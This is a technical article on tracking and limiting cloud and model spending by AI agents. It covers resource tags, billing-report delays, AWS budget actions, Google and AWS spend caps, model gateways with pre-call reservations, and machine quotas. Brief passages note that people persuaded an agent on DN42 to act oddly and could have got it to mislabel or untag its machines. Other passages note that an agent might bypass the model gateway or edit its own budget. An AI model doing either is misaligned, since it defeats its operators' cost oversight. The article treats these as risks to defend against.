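Neither provider has an exact counterpart to AWS's session tags. Google Cloud users usually give each agent its own service account (an identity for programs), which identifies the agent but not the run. The scheme for billing-07 would also have to change there, because label values can contain only lowercase letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. The owner's email address would have to become something like `finance-systems`, and the expiry time something like `20261002-2000`.

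### Resources that end up without tags

If billing-07 tags only its machines, a search for its `agent-id` finds nothing else. An employee who terminates those machines may think the cleanup is complete, although the disks, function and bucket are still there. The rule on `ec2:RunInstances` would have caught the untagged disks, but the function and bucket belong to other services and need their own rules.

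Some resources can't have tags, and others can't be tagged when they are created. AWS's guide to AgentCore lists 19 types of resource that support tags but only 16 that can receive them on creation. The other three include AgentCore Memory, where an agent stores information between sessions. Somebody has to tag these three types afterwards, and a rule that requires the tag in the creation request can't ensure that this happens.

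Denying every request without a tag, whatever the action, would also block requests that only read information, because they don't contain tags. An answer to a forum question, *SCP - Require tag Project on every resource*, warns that such a rule would make some services inoperable. For resources without tags, a separate account is more reliable.

Templates can also lose tags. CloudFormation copies a stack's tags to most of its resources, but by default not to disks that the template defines as part of a machine. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for creating resources from written descriptions, can apply default tags to everything it creates on AWS or Google Cloud. However, HashiCorp's *Create and implement a cloud resource tagging strategy* notes that the template's author, who may be the agent, can override them for individual resources.

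A rule that requires a tag on creation can also break a template that would have tagged everything correctly. AWS's *Example SCPs for tagging resources* gives the example of a secret, such as a stored password. CloudFormation creates the secret first and tags it in a second step, so the rule blocks its creation.

AWS has a separate feature called tag policies, which set the permitted keys and values for a whole organisation. AWS's *Enforce tagging consistency* explains that their basic rules can reject a wrong value but don't require a tag to be present. AWS's *Evaluating compliance for an account* (2026) says that untagged resources don't appear as violations in the compliance results, and tells customers to search for them with the query `tag:none`.

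In November 2025, AWS's *Validate and enforce required tags in CloudFormation, Terraform and Pulumi* announced a check for missing tags in templates. The operator can have it warn developers or block the deployment. The agent on DN42 reportedly used CloudFormation, so the check would have been useful there if the agent's template had no tags. The check has no effect on an agent that creates machines directly from the shell, as billing-07 does.

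### Requests without the agent's name

A cloud service often acts on an agent's behalf after the agent's request. For example, an agent might create an Auto Scaling group, which adds and removes machines as demand changes. The group can pass its tags on to the machines. These tags may be the only direct link to the agent, because CloudTrail doesn't record a source identity for actions that an AWS service carries out on someone's behalf. However, AWS warns that a tag policy that is stricter for machines than for groups can prevent the group from adding machines.

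The worker machines and the scheduled function in the running example have a similar problem. Billing-07 gave them the data-job role, but EC2 and Lambda assume the role for them and don't copy billing-07's session tags or source identity. When a worker writes to the storage bucket, the request log shows data-job and the machine's identifier. An employee can look up the machine and read its tags if the machine still exists.

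A separate role for each agent solves most of this, because a tag on the role applies to every machine and function that uses it. The operator then has to make sure that billing-07 can give its workers only its own role. The relevant AWS permission is `iam:PassRole`. AWS warns that controlling it through tags on the roles is unreliable, so the policy should list the permitted role by name.

Sub-agents usually share one session. If billing-07 starts 20 of them and one rents machines it doesn't need, all the requests have the same session tags, and the operator has to search the orchestrator's log to find out which sub-agent did it. The launcher could instead open a session for each sub-agent, with the same `agent-id` and a different `session-id`. AWS describes a similar arrangement in which one agent program holds separate temporary credentials for each of its tool connections. Separate sessions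 are less useful if the sub-agents have shell access on the same machine, because one may be able to read and use another's credentials.

Tags are least reliable when an agent writes them without any check. The agent may make a mistake, or someone else may influence it. The volunteers on DN42 persuaded an agent to build a website listing their happiness levels, and they could probably have persuaded it to label its machines `purpose = production` or remove the expiry time. An employee who later found the machines might then have left them running. When a resource's tags don't match the request log, the operator should trust the source identity in the log, as long as the launcher set it and the agent could not start its own session.

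## Tracking what each agent spends

Even when a machine is tagged correctly, its cost can take a day to appear under the agent's name, because the cloud provider first has to measure the usage, price it, attach the tag and publish the result. Model calls need separate tracking, because calling a model usually doesn't create a resource that the agent could tag.

### From usage to a cost report

AWS multiplies a machine's running time by its price and records the result in a line item, a row of billing data for one kind of usage over an hour or a day. It publishes these rows in its Cost and Usage Report, a set of files with the full detail, and charts the totals in Cost Explorer, on its website.

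AWS adds a tag to these rows only after someone activates the tag's key for cost reports. According to AWS's *IAM principal attribution*, activation requires access to the organisation's management account, which pays the bills. A team that gives its agent a separate AWS account can't activate a key from that account. Costs from before activation stay untagged.

On Azure, each service sends a resource's tags along with its usage data. Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* explains that a tag therefore covers only the usage recorded while it is on the resource. Google Cloud's labels work in a similar way. Suppose billing-07's four workers ran on Google Cloud for three hours at the same price, and the agent labelled them an hour late. A report grouped by `agent-id` would show $3.20 under `billing-07` and the other $1.60 under "Charges for other usage". Google Cloud's *Analyze billing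 data and cost trends with Reports* describes this category as covering every cost without the chosen label.

### Model calls by principal

Bedrock charges used to appear on the AWS bill as totals for each model, region and direction (tokens sent to the model or received from it). To find out who had made the calls, a company had to match the request log with the billing data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026), published on 9 April, announced cost rows that identify the IAM user or role that made the calls.

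Programs can reach Bedrock at two addresses, called endpoints, and the April feature covered only the one named bedrock-runtime. AWS added the other, bedrock-mantle, on 11 August (*Amazon Bedrock expands IAM principal cost allocation to the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, 2026). Before then, an agent that used both endpoints would have had only part of its model costs recorded under its own principal.

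The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tested the feature by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to reply "ok". Here are the main fields of one row from its *I tried checking IAM principal-based cost allocation (Amazon Bedrock) from CUR 2.0* (2026).

| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `line_item_iam_principal` | The full name of a test user | Who made the call |
| `line_item_resource_id` | A profile for Claude Sonnet 5 | Which model answered |
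| `line_item_usage_type` | Output tokens, Tokyo region | What AWS measured |
| `line_item_usage_start_date` and `line_item_usage_end_date` | 28 July 2026, 05:00 to 06:00 | When the usage took place |
| `line_item_usage_amount` | 0.000011 million tokens | 11 tokens |
| `line_item_unblended_cost` | $0.00011 | The charge, at $10 per million tokens |

The input tokens have a separate row, so even one call produces at least two rows. If the same user had made 50 such calls in that hour, AWS would have combined the output tokens from all 50 in one row. The report doesn't identify individual calls, so nobody can use it to find the cost of a single prompt.

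The principal column is most useful when the caller is a role. Classmethod found that the column then contains the role's name followed by the session name. When a program on an EC2 machine uses the machine's own role, the session name is the machine's identifier.

In the example so far, a separate company has billed the model calls. Suppose instead that billing-07 calls Claude on Bedrock and the launcher names the agent's session `billing-07-20261002-1500`. The model calls then appear under `assumed-role/data-job/billing-07-20261002-1500`. If one of the four workers also calls a model, its row ends in a machine identifier instead.

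Tags on the role or session also appear in the report once someone activates them. AWS adds `iamPrincipal/` to the front of their keys to distinguish them from resource tags. A company therefore has to search for two `agent-id` tags, one on the principal for model calls and one on the resource for machines and disks. To get a total for billing-07, an employee has to add the costs under both tags.

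### How late the figures are

AWS documents two delays that are easy to confuse. The first applies when a company sets up a new tag key. AWS's *Using IAM principal for cost allocation* states that a key can take up to 24 hours to appear on the page where an employee activates it, and up to 24 more to become active. For Bedrock, the key doesn't appear until a principal with that tag has made a call. The company waits only once for each key, so after it has activated `agent-id`, it can add a new agent with the value `billing-08` without another activation.

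The second delay affects every charge. According to AWS, the cost of a Bedrock call can take up to 24 hours to reach Cost Explorer and the Cost and Usage Report. AWS updates the report one to three times a day, and some services send their data later than others. The amounts are estimates until AWS issues the monthly invoice. Customers can turn on hourly figures in Cost Explorer, but these aren't updated every hour, and AWS says they can take up to 48 hours to become available.

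For a new key, the two delays add up. Suppose billing-07 makes its first model call at 3 p.m. on Friday, and the company has never used the key `agent-id` before.

| Latest time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Saturday, 3 p.m. | The key appears, and an employee activates it at once |
| Saturday, 6 p.m. | The costs of Friday's three-hour session appear, without the tag |
| Sunday, 3 p.m. | The key becomes active |
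| Monday, 3 p.m. | The first costs with the tag appear, if the agent is still making calls on Sunday |

The principal column doesn't depend on activation, so Saturday's data can already include the session name if the company created a report with the caller's identity switched on. AWS doesn't add the column to reports created without that setting.

Charges still appear late even when cost tracking has been active for months. A cost report that was 24 hours behind would have shown almost none of the DN42 agent's $6,531 in charges when its operator shut it down.

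Azure costs usually appear within 8 to 24 hours for customers on Microsoft's two main business agreements. Microsoft updates the current month's estimates six times a day. It can take up to 72 hours to close the accounts after a billing period ends, and charges may still change until the fifth day.

Google Cloud usually reports costs within a day but sometimes takes longer. For certain services, it also offers "live costs", near-real-time estimates that exclude credits and discounts. A customer's payment account may be charged 5 to 15 minutes after the usage, before any report shows what the charge was for.

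Customers who want to analyse their billing data themselves can have Google copy it to BigQuery, its database service. Google Cloud's *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery* gives no guarantee of how soon the data will arrive. Tags on individual resources can take up to an hour to reach the copy, and a resource that existed for less than an hour may appear without its tags. This makes it harder to track spending by agents, which often create a machine and delete it a few minutes later.

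These delays are normal, but faults can make them much longer. Harness, which sells a cost-management service, reported in *GCP Billing Delay* (2026) that Google's billing exports to BigQuery had been running late since about 10 January. Google told customers to use the billing pages on its website in the meantime, according to a notice reproduced in Terra's *Google delays in Billing data export to BigQuery*. Google fixed the problem on 18 January. A company that tracked its agents' spending only through BigQuery could have had incomplete figures for about eight days.

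Some cost tools hide recent data because readers could mistake partial figures for final ones. Vantage, for example, leaves out the latest two days by default. That makes sense for monthly accounts, but an employee looking for a runaway agent needs those two days.

### Session names instead of session tags

AWS advises against using session IDs, timestamps or random identifiers as tag values. Cost Explorer is designed to group costs by a small number of values, such as 12 teams. A tag key with a new value for every session would produce thousands of groups, most with only a few cents of spending.

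This advice conflicts with the tag scheme for billing-07, which includes a `session-id` and an expiry time. AWS's *Best practices for cost attribution* recommends keeping session IDs out of resource and principal tags altogether, but both tags are still useful for cleaning up machines. A reasonable compromise is to keep them but activate only the `agent-id` and `owner` keys for cost reports.

It can still get the cost of each session from the principal column. The following query, based on one that Classmethod used, adds up the model costs of every billing-07 session in October.

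```sql
SELECT line_item_iam_principal,
       SUM(line_item_unblended_cost) AS cost
FROM cost_report
WHERE billing_period = '2026-10'
  AND line_item_iam_principal LIKE '%/data-job/billing-07-%'
GROUP BY line_item_iam_principal
```

The result has one line for each session. The launcher must choose the session name, for the same reason it sets the tags. A session that later assumes a second role may appear under a different name, because the column contains the role session name, not the source identity.

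Using session names keeps Cost Explorer tidy, but the report files still grow. AWS warns that the number of rows increases with the number of identities that call each model. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions a day on one model, and AWS measures four kinds of tokens (input, output, and tokens written to and read from the cache). With daily totals, a shared identity produces four rows a day, or 120 in a 30-day month. Giving each session its own name raises the monthly total to 120,000 rows. AWS doesn't charge extra for the feature, but the company pays to store the larger files. A company whose sessions cost only a few cents each may decide that totals per agent are enough.

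### Agents behind a shared gateway

Many companies send all their agents' model calls through a model gateway, a server that can count, limit or block the calls. The gateway usually makes every Bedrock call under one AWS role. If 20 agents use the gateway and one starts looping, the bill shows only a higher cost for the gateway's role.

AWS's *Track Amazon Bedrock Costs by Caller Identity with IAM Principal-Based Cost Allocation* suggests three remedies. The company can give each team or application its own role behind the gateway, which works well for five teams but takes a lot of administration for hundreds of agents. It can tag the gateway's role, which separates costs by gateway but not by agent. The most precise remedy is for the gateway to open a separate session of its role for each caller.

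With separate sessions, the orchestrator sends each model call to the gateway with a token that proves which agent the call belongs to. The gateway checks the token and assumes its role, using the agent's name as the session name and the agent's details as session tags. It then makes the call with that session's temporary credentials. AWS records a different principal for each agent, although they all use the same role.

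The gateway should keep the credentials and reuse them until they expire. If it assumed the role again for every call, a session with 100 model calls would need 100 extra requests, and a busy gateway could exceed AWS's limit on such requests.

Anton Braverman, an engineer who runs AI systems at a large company, added this feature to the open-source gateway agentgateway. In *Invoice-Grade Attribution on Amazon Bedrock with Agentgateway*, Braverman (2026) writes that agentgateway previously gave its sessions random names, so the bill didn't separate its callers. An operator can now fill in the tags from a token that the gateway has verified or from a header, a line of text that the caller adds to its request. A header is a poor choice for agents because the caller controls it, so an agent could write billing-08 there by mistake and put its costs under the wrong name.

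If agentgateway can't work out a valid tag, it rejects the call. Braverman chose this because nobody can add a missing tag to the bill later, but it means a mistake in the gateway's settings can stop every agent from working. He claims to have found no other gateway that carries such tags through to the AWS bill, though he wrote the feature and has an interest in promoting it. A company with its own gateway can add the same step with the few lines of sample code in AWS's guide.

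None of this covers an agent that bypasses the gateway. If the data-job role has permission to call Bedrock, billing-07 can do so directly from its shell. AWS recommends a policy that denies Bedrock access to every role except the gateway's.

### Token counts and billing data

A gateway can also calculate costs itself. Each reply from a model includes the number of tokens used, which the gateway multiplies by the listed price per token. The cost is available as soon as the call ends, so an employee can watch a session's model costs rise while the session is running.

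| | Token count at the gateway | AWS billing report |
|---|---|---|
| When it is available | Right after each call | Usually within a day |
| Smallest unit | One call | One kind of usage per hour or day, for each principal |
| Prices | A list that the operator maintains | What AWS charges, including discounts |
| Machines, storage and data transfer | Missing | Included |
| Model calls that bypass the gateway | Missing | Included |

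The gateway's figure is an estimate. AWS's *Per-request metadata tagging* points out that such a calculation leaves out discounts, commitments and batch prices unless the operator builds them in. At the $10 rate from Classmethod's test, the gateway shows $20 for a session that produces 2 million output tokens, but AWS charges $17 if the company has negotiated a 15% discount. Caching can cause a larger error. An agent resends its whole conversation in every round, so a gateway that prices cached tokens like new ones may greatly overstate the cost of a long session.

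A wrong price list matters when the company charges its teams for their use, but much less when it is trying to spot a runaway agent, because a session that uses 50 times its normal number of tokens stands out even if the prices are off by 15%.

AWS offers something similar in Bedrock, where a program can attach up to 16 notes, such as a session ID, to each model call. Bedrock logs the notes with the call's token counts. In May, AWS extended this to more ways of calling a model (*Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution*, 2026). Session IDs fit better in these notes than in tags, because the notes never reach Cost Explorer. However, the notes are optional, Bedrock stores them only if the customer has turned on logging, and the bedrock-mantle endpoint doesn't accept them.

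Many companies will want both the token count for the current hour and the bill for the accounts. They can check one against the other by comparing totals for each model and kind of token. They can't match individual calls because, according to AWS's guide, the billing report has no request IDs, although the same page suggests using those IDs to match log entries to the report.

### A session with $40 missing

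Suppose one of billing-07's longer sessions costs $200. The four workers each run for a little over 31 hours, and the agent sends a lot of data out through a NAT gateway, a shared device that connects private machines to the internet.

| Item | Cost | Link to billing-07 |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $110 | Session name in the principal column |
| Worker machines | $50 | `agent-id` tag |
| Disks and stored data | $22 | None, because the agent didn't tag them |
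| Data transfer | $18 | None, because several agents share the NAT gateway |

The company can trace $160, or 80% of the cost. The model gateway's token count covers only the $110, or 55%.

Finding the other $40 takes some searching. AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* explains that Cost Explorer puts disks and NAT gateways under "EC2 - Other", separate from the machines. Cost Explorer also lists data transfer under the service that caused it, while the bill puts all transfer charges under one heading. An employee who compares the two may think the amounts don't match.

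If the company charges the finance team only for costs it can trace, somebody else pays the remaining $40. Many companies would divide such leftovers among their teams in proportion to their traced costs, which can be unfair. Suppose the support team's agent also has $160 in traced costs but no untraced costs. Each team pays half of the $40, for a total of $180, so support pays $20 of finance's costs. Finance also has less reason to tag its disks, because it pays only part of the cost of untagged ones.

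The missing 20% can also delay people from noticing a runaway agent. An employee who wants to step in when a session reaches $200 but sees only traced costs won't step in until the true total is $250, provided the traced share stays at 80%. Lowering the threshold to $160 in traced costs would correct for that.

But the share probably won't stay at 80% when something goes wrong. If the agent gets stuck copying the same files, its storage and transfer costs could rise from $40 to $400 while everything else stays the same. The session would then cost $560, but the report for billing-07 would still show $160. A loop of model calls would be much easier to notice because the gateway counts those immediately.

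The operator should therefore track untraced costs as a separate figure. If billing-07 is the only agent in the account, a jump from $40 to $400 is obvious. If 50 agents each leave $40 untraced, the same fault raises the total from $2,000 to $2,360, an 18% increase that could be mistaken for a busy day. If billing-07 had its own account and NAT gateway, the account's total would include the agent's full $560, though still up to a day late.

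## Budgets, alerts and spending caps

Operators tend to call all their spending controls "budgets", although some only send alerts and others block purchases. Any control that relies on reported costs can act only after those costs are reported.

| Control | What it does | Example for billing-07 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Sends a message when costs or activity pass a threshold | An email when the month's costs reach $16 |
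| Budget action | Changes permissions or stops machines after reported costs pass a threshold | AWS denies data-job any new machines at $16 |
| Cap checked before each purchase | Refuses a purchase that would take the total over the limit | The model gateway refuses a $2 call when $1 is left |
| Quota | Limits a quantity, such as machine size or requests per minute, whatever it costs | AWS refuses any machine with more than eight processors |

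Product names don't match these distinctions. Google Cloud's "spend caps", for example, take effect after estimated costs have passed the limit, so they are budget actions.

Many operators combine several controls. Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control*, a tutorial for the company's model gateway, gives each engineer's key an email alert at $300 a month, a block at $400 and a limit of 500 requests a minute. If each request cost 10 cents, an agent running at that limit would spend $50 a minute, leaving whoever received the email two minutes to react before the block.

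According to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), the most common gap in agent budgets is relying on alerts to stop spending. OpenAI's spend alerts don't stop requests. Requests fail at the limit only if the customer has turned on a separate hard-limit setting. Alerts also need a reader who understands them. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, Jyotika Singh of the security company Forcepoint says that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards, while finance teams rarely review prompts or agent design.

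### What a delay costs

An operator can estimate how far spending will go past a limit:

overspending ≈ rate × (data delay + evaluation delay + enforcement delay)

The rate is what the agent spends per hour. The data delay is the time from usage until a record of it becomes available. The evaluation delay is the time from then until the control checks the record, and the enforcement delay is the time from that check until the charges stop.

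The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour on average. With a total delay of 24 hours, the formula gives roughly $6,500, which is close to the actual bill. If an alert on machine creation and an automatic response cut the total delay to five minutes, the formula gives about $23.

The table below applies the same rate to several controls and uses the longest delay for each. The 24-hour, 8-hour and 15-minute delays reflect how the services work, but the shorter ones are assumptions.

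| Control | Data delay | Evaluation delay | Enforcement delay | Overspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS budget with an automatic action | 24 hours | 8 hours | 1 minute | $8,709 |
| Check of model-call logs every 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 minute | $95 |
| Alert on machine creation, automatic response | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute | $23 |
| Alert on machine creation, employee responds after half an hour | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 31 minutes | $159 |

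In the worst case, the AWS budget action would have come eight hours after the DN42 operator shut the agent down. The 15-minute check is modelled on a system at Jamf, a software company. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tokenomics at scale*, a function there adds up each engineer's daily Bedrock spending from the token logs and compares it with a limit. Such a check would miss spending on rented machines, which doesn't appear in those logs.

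The DN42 agent's actual hourly cost rose because each repeated template added more machines. If it had risen steadily from zero, it would have reached about $544 by the end of the day. A five-minute delay would then have cost less than $2 in the first hour but about $45 in the last. Stopping the agent after 12 hours would have cut the bill to about $1,633, a quarter of the total, rather than the half it would have been at a constant rate.

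Alerts on machine creation are fast because they don't use billing data. As InfoQ points out, CloudTrail logs a request to create machines within minutes. The operator writes a rule that sends a message or starts a program when certain requests appear in the log. InfoQ recommends rules for `RunInstances`, which creates machines, `CreateStack`, which creates a CloudFormation stack, and `InvokeModel`, which calls a model on Bedrock. A rule for repeated `CreateStack` requests might have caught the duplicates on DN42 if the agent created a new stack each time.

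The log doesn't show whether a new machine is part of the job. An alert for every new machine would also go off for billing-07's four ordinary workers, so Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who publicised the $14,000 Bedrock bill, suggests alerting only on large machine types. For model calls, the alert has to count requests over time, since an agent may make hundreds in a normal session.

### Budget actions on AWS

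AWS Budgets can act on the customer's behalf when costs or usage exceed a threshold. AWS's *Configuring a budget action* explains that the threshold can be an amount or a percentage and can apply to actual or forecast costs. An action can run automatically or wait for approval, but waiting adds the approver's response time to the enforcement delay.

AWS's *Configuring budget actions* lists three kinds of action. AWS can attach a policy to a user, group or role, for instance one that prevents data-job from creating machines. It can apply a service control policy to a whole account. It can stop EC2 machines or databases that the customer has chosen.

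Suppose the operator of billing-07 sets a $20 budget and has AWS deny `RunInstances` when spending reaches $16. The agent creates its four workers at 3 p.m. on Friday and leaves them running. Together they cost $1.60 an hour, so spending reaches $16 at 1 a.m. on Saturday, but the cost data may not include this until 1 a.m. on Sunday. AWS refreshes the data up to three times a day, so the denial may not take effect until 9 a.m. on Sunday. By then the workers would have cost $67.20, and they would keep running because the denial only prevents the agent from creating more.

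The action that stops machines only covers those the customer chose in advance, so it can't stop any that an agent creates later. On DN42, it could have stopped the first five machines but not the duplicates. The operator could instead have the budget send a message to a program that finds and terminates every machine tagged `agent-id = billing-07`.

A company can use its management account to apply a service control policy to an agent's account, but not to stop the machines running there. To stop them, it has to set up a budget action inside the agent's own account, where it must also prevent the agent from editing or deleting the budget. When AWS (2020) introduced budget actions, it explained that the policy actions reset at the start of each budget period. With a monthly budget, an agent blocked on 30 October could start creating machines again on 1 November.

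*How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, a guide by Convective, a consultancy that manages AWS accounts, advises customers to treat AWS Budgets as a smoke alarm, not a cap. That is a fair description of how AWS Budgets works against a fast-moving agent, but an automatic denial is still useful against slow overspending, such as by an agent that rents one extra machine every few days.

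### Disabling billing on Google Cloud

Google Cloud customers can cut off a whole project by unlinking it from its billing account. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* gives sample code for doing this automatically.

1. The budget sends its current total to a message channel several times a day.
2. Each message starts a small function, which compares the total with the budget.
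3. If the total is higher, the function removes the project's billing account.
4. Google Cloud ends every service in the project, including the free ones.

This stops the machines that an AWS denial policy would leave running. It also stops everything else in the project, including the function itself if it runs there, and someone then has to re-enable billing by hand. Google Cloud's *Control resource usage with notifications* warns that Google eventually deletes all the project's resources, and offers a less drastic function that shuts down the virtual machines but leaves stored data alone. For billing-07, this second function would end the largest charge and preserve the results.

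Google doesn't guarantee that disabling billing will keep a project within its budget, because costs can arrive after the shutdown. A customer with $100 to spend should therefore set the budget below that amount. But a few hours' delay at $272 an hour would use up any reasonable margin.

The function can also fail without anyone noticing. Google's Python sample only simulates the shutdown until the customer changes a setting. In *Mistake in guide*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the JavaScript sample used to work but now looked for the budget message in the wrong place. If the function can't read the message, billing stays on. The only way to be sure the function works is to test it on a spare project with a budget of a few cents.

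The function also needs broad permissions. Google's setup script makes it an administrator of the billing account, which may pay for many other projects. An agent that could edit the function or use its identity could disable billing for all of them, so the function should run in a project the agent can't access.

A budget on Microsoft Azure only sends notifications unless the customer connects it to an action group, a list of people to notify and programs to start. One of those programs can shut down the agent's machines. It has to release ("deallocate") them, because Azure keeps charging for a machine if only its operating system has shut down. Azure normally evaluates budgets once a day, using cost data that is 8 to 24 hours old, so the response can take about two days. Free and credit-based subscriptions have a spending limit that disables their resources when the credit runs out, but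 it isn't available to ordinary pay-as-you-go customers.

### The caps of 2026

Providers introduced many spending caps in 2026. In March, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly limits for projects that use Google's Gemini models. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) counted five more caps from OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google between 18 June and 26 August. At least two of them weren't entirely new. OpenAI had removed its hard limits on API spending earlier in the year and restored them on 22 July. Its June control for ChatGPT Enterprise replaced a weekly limit with a monthly one.

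Google Cloud extended its caps beyond Gemini in July, and they now cover the Gemini API, Google's platform for building agents, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Nambi (2026) says in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that caps on AI services take effect within minutes after spending reaches the limit. Google does this by estimating costs from list prices instead of waiting for the final figures. A customer with a 15% discount and a $100 cap therefore loses access after about $85 of real spending.

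According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, when spending reaches the limit, Google Cloud pauses new use of one service in one project but completes requests that have already started. It deletes nothing, and it keeps charging for persistent resources such as disks. If someone lifts the cap, the service runs without a limit for the rest of the month unless they also set a higher amount.

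The documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, says these caps are not hard limits. In its example, a customer with a $10 cap spends $11 because of the reporting delay and has to pay the extra dollar. The customer then raises the cap to $20, which leaves $9 for the rest of the month.

AWS announced spending limits for whole projects in September. The minimum limit is $20 a month, and AWS was introducing the limits gradually, for new customers only, according to Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026). When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources, including the rented machines that Google's caps don't cover.

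AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay before tax. Its documentation also mentions usage in a paused project "that was not charged", which suggests that AWS, unlike Google, may absorb the cost of its own delay. Customers who want to avoid a sudden stop can turn on three earlier measures:

- About seven days before the project would reach its limit, AWS blocks new resources.
- About five days before, it pauses idle ones.
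- About four days before, it pauses the resources that cost the most.

These measures suit gradual increases in spending. An agent can use up a month's budget in an afternoon, without the seven days' warning AWS needs. AWS judges whether a machine is idle from its last 14 days of activity, so workers that billing-07 abandoned on Friday probably wouldn't count as idle by Monday.

AWS also uses "pause" broadly, to include terminating machines and deleting resources. For a costly EC2 machine, AWS copies the disks and then terminates the machine. For a model with reserved capacity on Bedrock, it deletes the reservation. If the customer had fine-tuned the model, AWS also deletes the model's weights, so the customer has to train it again. If a project reaches its limit and the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

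These risks are one reason companies hesitate to use hard caps. In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) acknowledges that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget. He expects that most would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, and wants caps on by default, with a clear option to remove them. Default caps make sense for an account where an agent runs experiments. A hospital's booking system should probably have alerts and quotas instead, and its operator can run agents in a separate account with a cap.

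A cap also depends on correct metering. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that in August 2025 a pricing error led Google to charge developers for image tokens they had never generated. A cap based on the same faulty figures would have limited the charges only by cutting off applications that were working normally.

### Reserving money before a call

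In December, AWS announced Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which lets a company set a dollar budget for each user, group or application. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman as saying the gateway enforces the budget before a request reaches the model. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* reports that administrators can set different limits for different kinds of work, such as a higher limit for research than for accounting.

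Checking the balance before each call removes most of the delay, but agents working in parallel can still exceed the budget. Suppose 20 agents share a $100 budget and have spent $95. All 20 call a model at the same moment, and the gateway allows each call because $5 is left. Each call costs $2, so the total reaches $135.

The gateway overspent even though the balance was correct at every check, because it subtracted the cost of each call only after the call had finished. It can prevent this by reserving the money before each call starts.

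1. The gateway calculates the most that the call could cost.
2. In a single operation, it checks that the balance covers this amount and subtracts it.
3. If the balance is too low, it refuses the call.
4. When the reply arrives, it works out the actual cost and returns the rest to the balance.

With a maximum of $2 a call, the gateway accepts two calls and refuses the other 18, so the total stops at $99. The check and the subtraction have to be one operation because otherwise another call could pass the check before the subtraction happens. A gateway that runs on several machines needs one shared balance for the same reason.

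The disadvantage is that the gateway refuses some calls the budget could have covered. Suppose each call could cost up to $2 but actually costs 50 cents. The remaining $5 would pay for ten calls, but with reservations only two can run at first, and the others have to wait or try again. After seven calls the total is $98.50, and the gateway refuses the other three because each might cost $2.

Better estimates reduce this loss. A gateway can count the tokens in a request before sending it, and the request can set a maximum length for the reply. At an assumed $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a request with 100,000 input tokens and a limit of 32,000 output tokens could cost up to $0.52. If the reply has only 800 tokens, the request costs about $0.21. Lowering the output limit to 4,000 tokens would reduce the reservation to $0.24, but it would cut off any longer reply,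 perhaps in the middle of a tool request.

Amazon Braket, AWS's service for renting quantum computers, lets customers set a spending limit for a device. Braket counts the estimated cost of queued tasks as well as the money already spent, and it rejects a task before it runs if the task would exceed the limit.

Reservations are harder for ordinary machines because they run until someone stops them, so they have no maximum cost. The operator could instead reserve enough money for a fixed period. For billing-07, four workers at $0.40 an hour from 3 p.m. to the expiry time of 8 p.m. would need $8. The cost would stay within that amount only if a separate program terminated the workers at 8 p.m.

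### Machines outside the cap

A company can only cap spending that passes through the service where it sets the cap. Baker, who writes for the software-management company Torii, points out that AWS can limit an agent's use of Bedrock but has no record of what the same team spends on Gemini. Torii has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is correct and also applies to the machines an agent creates. A model gateway handles requests for text, but the command that creates a machine goes from the agent's shell to EC2, so the gateway can't count or block it.

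On DN42, a cap on model calls could have reduced the AWS bill only by ending the agent's loop before it created more copies.

Reaching a model cap can leave machines running. Suppose billing-07 uses up its model budget at 5 p.m. on Friday, an hour before it would have terminated its workers. Its model provider refuses the next call and the loop ends, but the four workers keep running and cost another $102.40 by 9 a.m. on Monday. The operator can avoid this by having the orchestrator terminate the workers when the provider refuses a call, which doesn't require a model. According to Guildwise HQ, Anthropic returns an error that includes the time when access will resume. The orchestrator can use this error to detect the cap and start the cleanup.

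The period a cap covers also matters. Baker distinguishes caps on a single run, such as those from Anthropic and AWS, from the monthly caps of OpenAI and Google. If a company expects 300 sessions a month at $10 each and sets a monthly cap of $3,000, one runaway session on the first day could spend it all and block the other 299. A cap of $20 per session would stop it much earlier. A monthly cap is better at catching many small costs that add up, so it makes sense to use both.

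### Quotas on size and rate

Budget actions and caps are meant to shorten the delay in the formula. A quota limits the rate, so any delay costs less. The provider applies the quota when a request arrives, without needing cost data.

The following rule, which a company can use in a service control policy, allows only two types of machine.

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
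  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "ec2:InstanceType": ["t4g.small", "m8g.2xlarge"]
    }
  }
}
```

The DN42 agent asked for m8g.12xlarge machines, so AWS would have refused its first request under this rule. The agent could still have created many smaller machines, so the operator also needs a limit on the total. AWS sets a quota for the number of virtual processors an account can use at once in each region (a group of data centres in one area).

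Suppose billing-07 has its own account for its workers, each an m8g.2xlarge with eight processors, at an assumed $0.40 an hour. With a quota of 32 processors, the agent can run at most four workers, for $1.60 an hour, so a 24-hour delay costs at most $38.40. The quota applies separately in each region, so an agent that could use ten regions could spend $384 a day. Convective's controls for this kind of account include region locks, which confine the account to chosen regions.

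The quota doesn't cover disks, load balancers or data transfer, and it can block legitimate work. If the finance team needs 200 machines for an urgent rerun, somebody has to raise the limit first.

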